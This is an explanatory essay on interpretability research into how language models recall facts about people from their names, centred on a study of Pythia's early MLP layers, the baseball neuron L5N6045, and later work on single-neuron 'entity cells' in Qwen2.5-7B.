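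The readout found the sport at the surname's position by about layer 6, even when the input was only the name. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards did little harm, but removing it in layer 0 or layer 1 did severe damage, because attention in those layers brings the first name to the surname's position. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so the layer 0 MLP receives only the current token's embedding and acts as a second embedding table. For two-token names, the input to layer 2 is then roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

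This leaves five MLP layers, 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons. Their input is linear in the two names, their output passes through a linear readout, and no attention pattern remains that could combine the names. If the answer requires a conjunction of the names, these neurons have to compute it.

Ending the stack at layer 6 is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Accuracy rises fairly continuously with each layer included, and the team says almost any endpoint from 4 to 15 would have worked. They believe the later MLP layers mostly amplify a sport that the early layers have already looked up. But they also note that amplification improves the loss without changing accuracy. Accuracy rose from 85% to 94% between layers 6 and 15, so the later layers probably do some of the lookup too.

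### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is *single-step detokenization*. Detokenization means combining several tokens into one concept, and here each neuron does this directly with its own AND. A neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the hypothesis lets neurons share athletes. For example, a neuron could compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Tim} + \text{Jordan} + \text{Duncan} - 1)$$

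One neuron is on for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, but also for the unwanted names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Each athlete activates many neurons, and each neuron serves a different set of athletes, so their correct contributions add up and their errors mostly cancel. With this kind of shared code, four neurons can tell six pairs of names apart.

The unwanted names come from a general limit on what one neuron can do. Before the activation function, a neuron's response $z$ is linear in the two names, so

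$$z(\text{Michael Jordan}) + z(\text{Tim Duncan}) = z(\text{Michael Duncan}) + z(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls this the parallelogram constraint and uses it to explain why a model cannot detect in one step that two digits add up to 5. A neuron that is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

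The second hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, avoids the limit by using two stages. The first few layers turn each full name into a scrambled code, or hash, that is nearly perpendicular to the code of every other name, even one that shares a word with it. Later layers then look up the code. If the four names above have perpendicular codes of length 1, a neuron whose key is the sum of the codes for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan has a match score of 1 for each of those names and 0 for the other two. The hashing stage stores no facts, and even a layer with random weights should hash names fairly well.

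Google DeepMind stated both hypotheses in an extreme form on purpose, so that they would make predictions that could fail.

| Question | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Do the five layers use each other's output? | No, they work in parallel | Yes |
| Do the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete? | Yes, because the AND is the same | Not necessarily |
| Where does the AND happen? | In the neurons that write the sport | In earlier neurons |
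| Can a classifier find the sport after the first layers? | Increasingly, as each layer adds some | Not until the lookup begins |
| Do the first layers respond alike to famous and unknown names? | No | Yes |

### Testing single-step detokenization

To see whether the layers work in parallel, the team cut the path from each MLP layer to each later one by replacing the signal along it with its average. This made the model significantly worse, especially when the path started at layer 2. Replacing the signal with one from another athlete gave similar results. The loss changed much more than accuracy did, as expected when many components contribute to the answer.

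The damage from cutting the path is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears. Suppose layer 2 always doubles the surname's vector, whoever the athlete is. Layer 3 would then depend on the doubled vector, and cutting the path would impair layer 3 even though layer 2 looks nothing up.

The next test compared neurons across nine facts about Michael Jordan: his sport, his college's state, his draft year, his team, the team he owned, his film, his league, an Olympic year and his shirt number. The researchers replaced the activation of every neuron in layers 2–6, one at a time, with its average over all the athletes. For each fact, they recorded how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed. If one set of neurons responds to "Michael Jordan" and writes all the facts the model has stored about him, a neuron that affects the answer about his sport should also affect the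 answer about his team.

The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between his draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. So if some neurons recognise the whole name, each writes only a subset of the facts. The team cautions that self-repair might distort the effects of ablating single neurons. The test also covered only one athlete, who is very famous.

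The third test used the non-linear excess to locate where the conjunction arises. For each athlete, the team took the neurons whose excess grew across the activation function and multiplied each neuron's growth by its effect on the readout through head 20. They then divided the sum of these products by the total excess in the readout. Under single-step detokenization, this ratio should be close to 100%, because the neurons that write the sport also compute the AND. The median ratio was about 23%.

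Most of the conjunction therefore seems to reach these neurons from earlier layers instead of arising in them, which agrees with the path test. The fixed-transformation explanation does not apply to this experiment, because it separates neurons that compute an AND from neurons that pass one on. This experiment is the most complicated of the three, a "difference of difference of differences", and the team warns against relying on it too heavily. Together, the tests are strong evidence against a model in which every neuron works alone, though the 23% means a minority of the work may happen in a single step.

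### Testing hash and lookup

The pure hashing hypothesis also failed. The team trained a simple classifier on 80% of the names to predict the sport from the residual stream after each layer, and tested it on the other 20%. If the first layers only scrambled the names, accuracy on unseen names would stay at chance until the lookup began. Instead, it rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Accuracy was already about 50%, against 33% for guessing, on the sum of the two name vectors before any of the five layers. Some athletes have rare names whose embeddings already contain information about the sport.

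The first layers also distinguish famous names from unknown ones. When the team recombined first names and surnames from the list, the MLP outputs were larger for real athletes' names than for the invented ones. Hashing should produce outputs of similar size for both.

A more favourable result came from a test of linearity. Take two athletes, swap their surnames, and compare the midpoint of a layer's outputs for the real pair with the midpoint for the swapped pair:

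$$\left|\frac{M(\text{Michael Jordan}) + M(\text{Tim Duncan})}{2} - \frac{M(\text{Michael Duncan}) + M(\text{Tim Jordan})}{2}\right|$$

If the layer $M$ is linear in the names, the two midpoints coincide and the distance is zero. The score is this distance divided by the distance obtained when arbitrary unknown names replace the swapped pair, so a score near 1 means that the layer has removed all trace of the shared words. Most of the MLP layers scored 60–70%, with layer 2 slightly lower. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 20–40%, so training made the layers less linear than they would be by default. In the residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, the score rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

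But a layer of lookup neurons would also break linearity. If one neuron responds only to Michael Jordan and another only to Tim Duncan, the first midpoint contains both their values and the second contains neither. The expression inside the bars is half the non-linear excess of the layer's output, with Tim Duncan as the single "neither" case. The test shows that the layers compute conjunctions of names, which both hypotheses require, but it gives little evidence about whether those conjunctions are meaningless codes.

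The team ended up with a weaker hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly hash but also write some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. They found it consistent with their evidence but extremely hard to falsify, which is a serious weakness.

### The baseball neuron: lookup or amplifier?

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) stood out from the rest. It is more active on baseball players than on other athletes, with a ROC AUC of 89.3%. This is the probability that it is more active on a randomly chosen baseball player than on a randomly chosen athlete from another sport, and chance would be 50%. Through head 20, its value raises the score of "baseball" and lowers that of "football".

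As already reported, the loss on baseball players rises from 0.167 to 0.284 with mean ablation and 0.559 with zero ablation. This rules out a correcting neuron, because the neuron is on for these players and contributes to the right answer. For a typical baseball player, the probability of the right answer falls from 85% to 75% with mean ablation and 57% with zero ablation. The model usually still favours "baseball" without the neuron, so other routes must supply much of the answer.

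The neuron is probably partly on for athletes who don't play baseball too. Mean ablation lowers the typical baseball player's log-odds by about 0.6 and zero ablation by about 1.4, which suggests that the mean activation is more than half of the activation on baseball players. If the neuron were off for all other athletes and a third of the athletes played baseball, the mean would be only a third of that activation. This calculation is rough because it treats all baseball players as one average player. If the neuron is partly on for other athletes, some of its effect could come from a linear route. The AUC can't show whether it does, because it depends only on the order of the activations and not on whether the pre-activation changes sign.

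The remaining possibility is that L5N6045 is a signal-boosting neuron. GELU preserves the order of its inputs except well below zero, so the pre-activation must have almost as high an AUC as the activation. Since the pre-activation is a linear function of the residual stream, a linear function of the stream could already separate most of these baseball players from the rest by layer 5. Either an earlier layer had written a common "plays baseball" direction, which the neuron amplifies, or each player had an individual code and the neuron's key is a learned sum of those codes. The neuron performs a lookup only in the second case.

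Google DeepMind found signs of amplification in the weights. The neuron's input and output weights have a cosine of 0.456, so the neuron responds to some of what it writes. Its input weights have a cosine of 0.22 with the direction that raises "baseball" through head 20, and 0.184 with the direction that raises "baseball" relative to the other sports. Two random vectors of 2,560 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so all three values are far above chance.

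To test how much the neuron depends on these three directions, the team removed them from its input weights. The AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83% (they give the baseline as 89.3% elsewhere), so the neuron does more than amplify an answer already in the form that later layers read. But an earlier layer could represent "plays baseball" along some other direction, and L5N6045 could translate this into the one that head 20 reads. Removing the three directions would not affect that signal. The classifiers trained on earlier layers identified the sport of unseen athletes better than chance, so some shared information about the sport existed before layer 5.

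The team tried to rule this out with an experiment that it later disowned. For each athlete, they removed from the residual stream everything in the space spanned by all the other athletes, about 60% of the dimensions. The remainder was supposed to be unique to that athlete, so if the neuron could still detect baseball players from it, the neuron must have been using individual codes. The AUC was about 60%, worse than before but better than chance.

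The test is flawed because removing the other athletes' vectors does not remove everything an athlete shares with them. Suppose the first of three coordinates means "plays baseball", and the other two hold information about individual athletes. The only other athlete in the set is a baseball player at (1, 1, 0). A new baseball player at (1, 0, 1) has the remainder (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still contains half of the baseball signal. A new basketball player at (0, 0, 1) has the remainder (0, 0, 1), with no baseball signal. A neuron that only amplifies the first coordinate would therefore separate the two and pass as a lookup neuron. Something similar can happen with 1,500 noisy vectors in 2,560 dimensions. The team published the experiment anyway as a warning.

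L5N6045 is best described as a neuron that amplifies an earlier signal and may also look something up. The team cites it as an example of signal boosting when discussing the excess, but then argues that it is "not just signal-boosting". A cleaner test would compute the neuron's own excess for each baseball player, before and after GELU, using recombined names as the near misses.

The neuron is not purely about baseball either. On news text it responded to baseball-like contexts and to some other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader gave Google DeepMind a plausible explanation for the "goal" example. Goalkeeping belongs to soccer, and the neuron pushes down "football" in its American sense, so it may partly be a neuron against American football. Nobody seems to have tested this.

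### The argument that there is nothing to find

The team says it "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the five layers. After six or seven months of full-time work, they recommend treating early MLP layers as a black box that turns the tokens of a name into a "multi-token embedding", a vector from which later layers can read many facts. Researchers would then study what the vector contains rather than how the model computes it. The team also says the problem was underdetermined, because they had 1,500 facts to explain 50,000 neurons.

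The series also argues more generally that failure was to be expected. Google DeepMind uses "microfeature" for a property that picks out one example, such as "is Michael Jordan", and "macrofeature" for a property that many examples share and that might help with new ones. "First name is George" is a macrofeature, though a useless one for predicting someone's sport. In a pure memorisation task, knowing the answers for some examples does not help with others, beyond showing which answers are common.

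1. In such a task, the model has no macrofeature available that predicts the answer. If it had one, it could generalise.
2. Every intermediate state therefore represents either an irrelevant macrofeature or some arbitrary combination of microfeatures.
3. Explaining a circuit means breaking it into steps whose intermediate results have a meaning. Here they have none, so the only explanation is the complete list of inputs and outputs.

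For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. We can write the neuron as $3 \times (\text{is LeBron James}) + 1 \times (\text{is Aaron Judge})$, and so on through the list of athletes, and the network's output as a sum of such tables. This description is exact, but for a finite list of inputs it fits every neuron in any network, including networks that generalise. Like the key-value formula, it therefore can't distinguish a real lookup from another circuit with the same output.

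Step 3 is the most doubtful, because a microfeature can have a clear meaning. The team accepts that one neuron per athlete would be easy to understand and rejects it only as inefficient. A model that has to store a single fact about each person gains nothing by first identifying the person. But Pythia has stored at least nine facts about Michael Jordan, so it could save computation by identifying him once and using the result to look up all nine. "Is Michael Jordan" would then be a meaningful intermediate result, even though it does not help with any other athlete.

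An explanation can also describe how a memory is organised without giving meaning to each neuron. In the memories that Garcia and colleagues construct, the values mix all the stored answers, yet a short formula explains how the memories work. The team accepts this possibility and gives an example in which each neuron provides a poor but independent estimate and the sum of many estimates is accurate. Their practical objection is that after an experiment refutes one such scheme, many similar ones remain, and most are harder to refute than the first.

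The first step doesn't quite hold for athletes either. Surnames alone predict the sport better than chance, and a name's origin may give further hints. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb", like English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorise "children". They argue that the rules of thumb are too weak to explain the model's accuracy, which is fair, since the classifier was only about 50% accurate on the names alone.

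One reader objected that the series cited toy models as support but showed no results from them. The team replied that it had run several such experiments, training small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and had left them out because the results were all negative. Those results may well be sound, but outsiders can't check whether a flawed method produced them. Another reader suggested that models might memorise facts through other facts, as people do with mnemonics, which would create meaningful intermediate steps even for facts that look arbitrary.

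Another proposal was to retrain the five layers with one athlete's sport changed and see which weights moved. The team answered that retraining cannot distinguish changing the stored fact from adding a stronger one elsewhere, a problem that also affects model editing. A reader also asked whether the five layers might all do the same computation in different ways. The team replied that cutting the paths between them breaks the model. This shows that the layers depend on each other, but some of their work could still be duplicated.

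Some researchers accept that memorised facts lack intermediate structure and look for where they sit in the weights. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, starts from the observation that changing a weight direction barely affects the overall loss if only a few examples use it, but affects it a lot if many do. Goodfire uses this difference to edit out memorised content. Such a method could help locate a lookup, but it does not show which neuron recognises which name.

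### What later studies of the same question found

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts and finds which parts are active on a given text. It applied this method to GPT-2 Small on two prompts about athletes. In the MLP of layer 0, two parts were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", from the basketball player Kobe Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods", from Tiger Woods's name. Suppressing one athlete's parts greatly lowered the probability of his sport and had little effect on the other athlete's.

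The paper suggests that the model may store some facts as early as the first MLP layer. However, "Kobe" and "Bryant" seem to carry "basketball" separately, as they would in a linear route. The test included no near misses, such as another person called Bryant, so the result could also come from word associations that add up. Two athletes are also too few to generalise from.

In work published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced the same Michael Jordan prompt in an 18-layer model. They replaced its MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose learned features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and two paths contributed to that answer. One started from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, while the other started from the name and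 promoted basketball while suppressing football. Suppressing either path changed the answer a lot but affected the other path much less, so the two work mostly in parallel.

The researchers found a "complex set of mechanisms" at the surname, much as the DeepMind team had. One feature in layer 1 already responded to the pair "Michael Jordan". Others responded to "Michael", other celebrities, or unrelated things as well, including one more active on "synergy" than on the name.

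The feature for the full name looks like a completed lookup in layer 1, but cross-layer features tend to make lookups seem earlier and simpler than they are. On a prompt about Copenhagen, features trained separately for each layer formed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer features collapsed the whole chain into layer 1. The researchers consider this both an advantage and a risk, since the real model may contain the chain. The collapse also removes the steps needed to tell a lookup neuron from one that boosts an existing signal.

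The strongest evidence for single-neuron lookups comes from a newer model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation. (The title refers to an old hypothesis in neuroscience that a single brain cell might recognise one's grandmother.) For each of 200 popular entities, they ran several prompts that asked about different things, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the end of the name, rescaled it by the neuron's mean and spread on unrelated prompts to give $z$, and ranked the neurons by

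$$S = \frac{\text{mean}(z)^2}{\text{standard deviation}(z)}$$

A neuron gets a high score if it responds strongly and about equally on all the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best neuron was in layers 0–5 for 99% of the entities, although the search covered all 28 layers.

To test whether these neurons matter, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by negative numbers. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. In a second experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average entity vector at that position, and switched on one entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared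 with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. A single neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities tested this way. The search found the same neuron for most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name, and it gave similar results for acronyms and translations of other entities' names.

The sufficiency test used only the 109 of 262 questions that the model could already answer, and the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they note can make the results optimistic. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is much stronger than ablation because it removes the neuron's contribution and then adds three times as much in the opposite direction. This could do great damage even if the neuron's ordinary role is modest. Trump is not a close comparison for Obama because their names have no part in common. Michelle Obama would be a better test of whether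 the neuron responds to the person or the surname. The evidence that the neurons matter was weaker in the other six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Unlike the neurons in the DeepMind team's hypotheses, the Obama neuron seems to write who the person is, and later components read his spouse or birthplace from that. This would be a lookup in two steps, from name to identity and from identity to fact, with a meaningful intermediate result that is unexpected under the memorisation argument. In Pythia, by contrast, hardly any neuron mattered for several of the nine facts about Michael Jordan. The disagreement could come from the models or from the interventions, since the Pythia test replaced activations with their average and the Qwen test reversed and tripled them. Running both interventions on both models would show which one is responsible.
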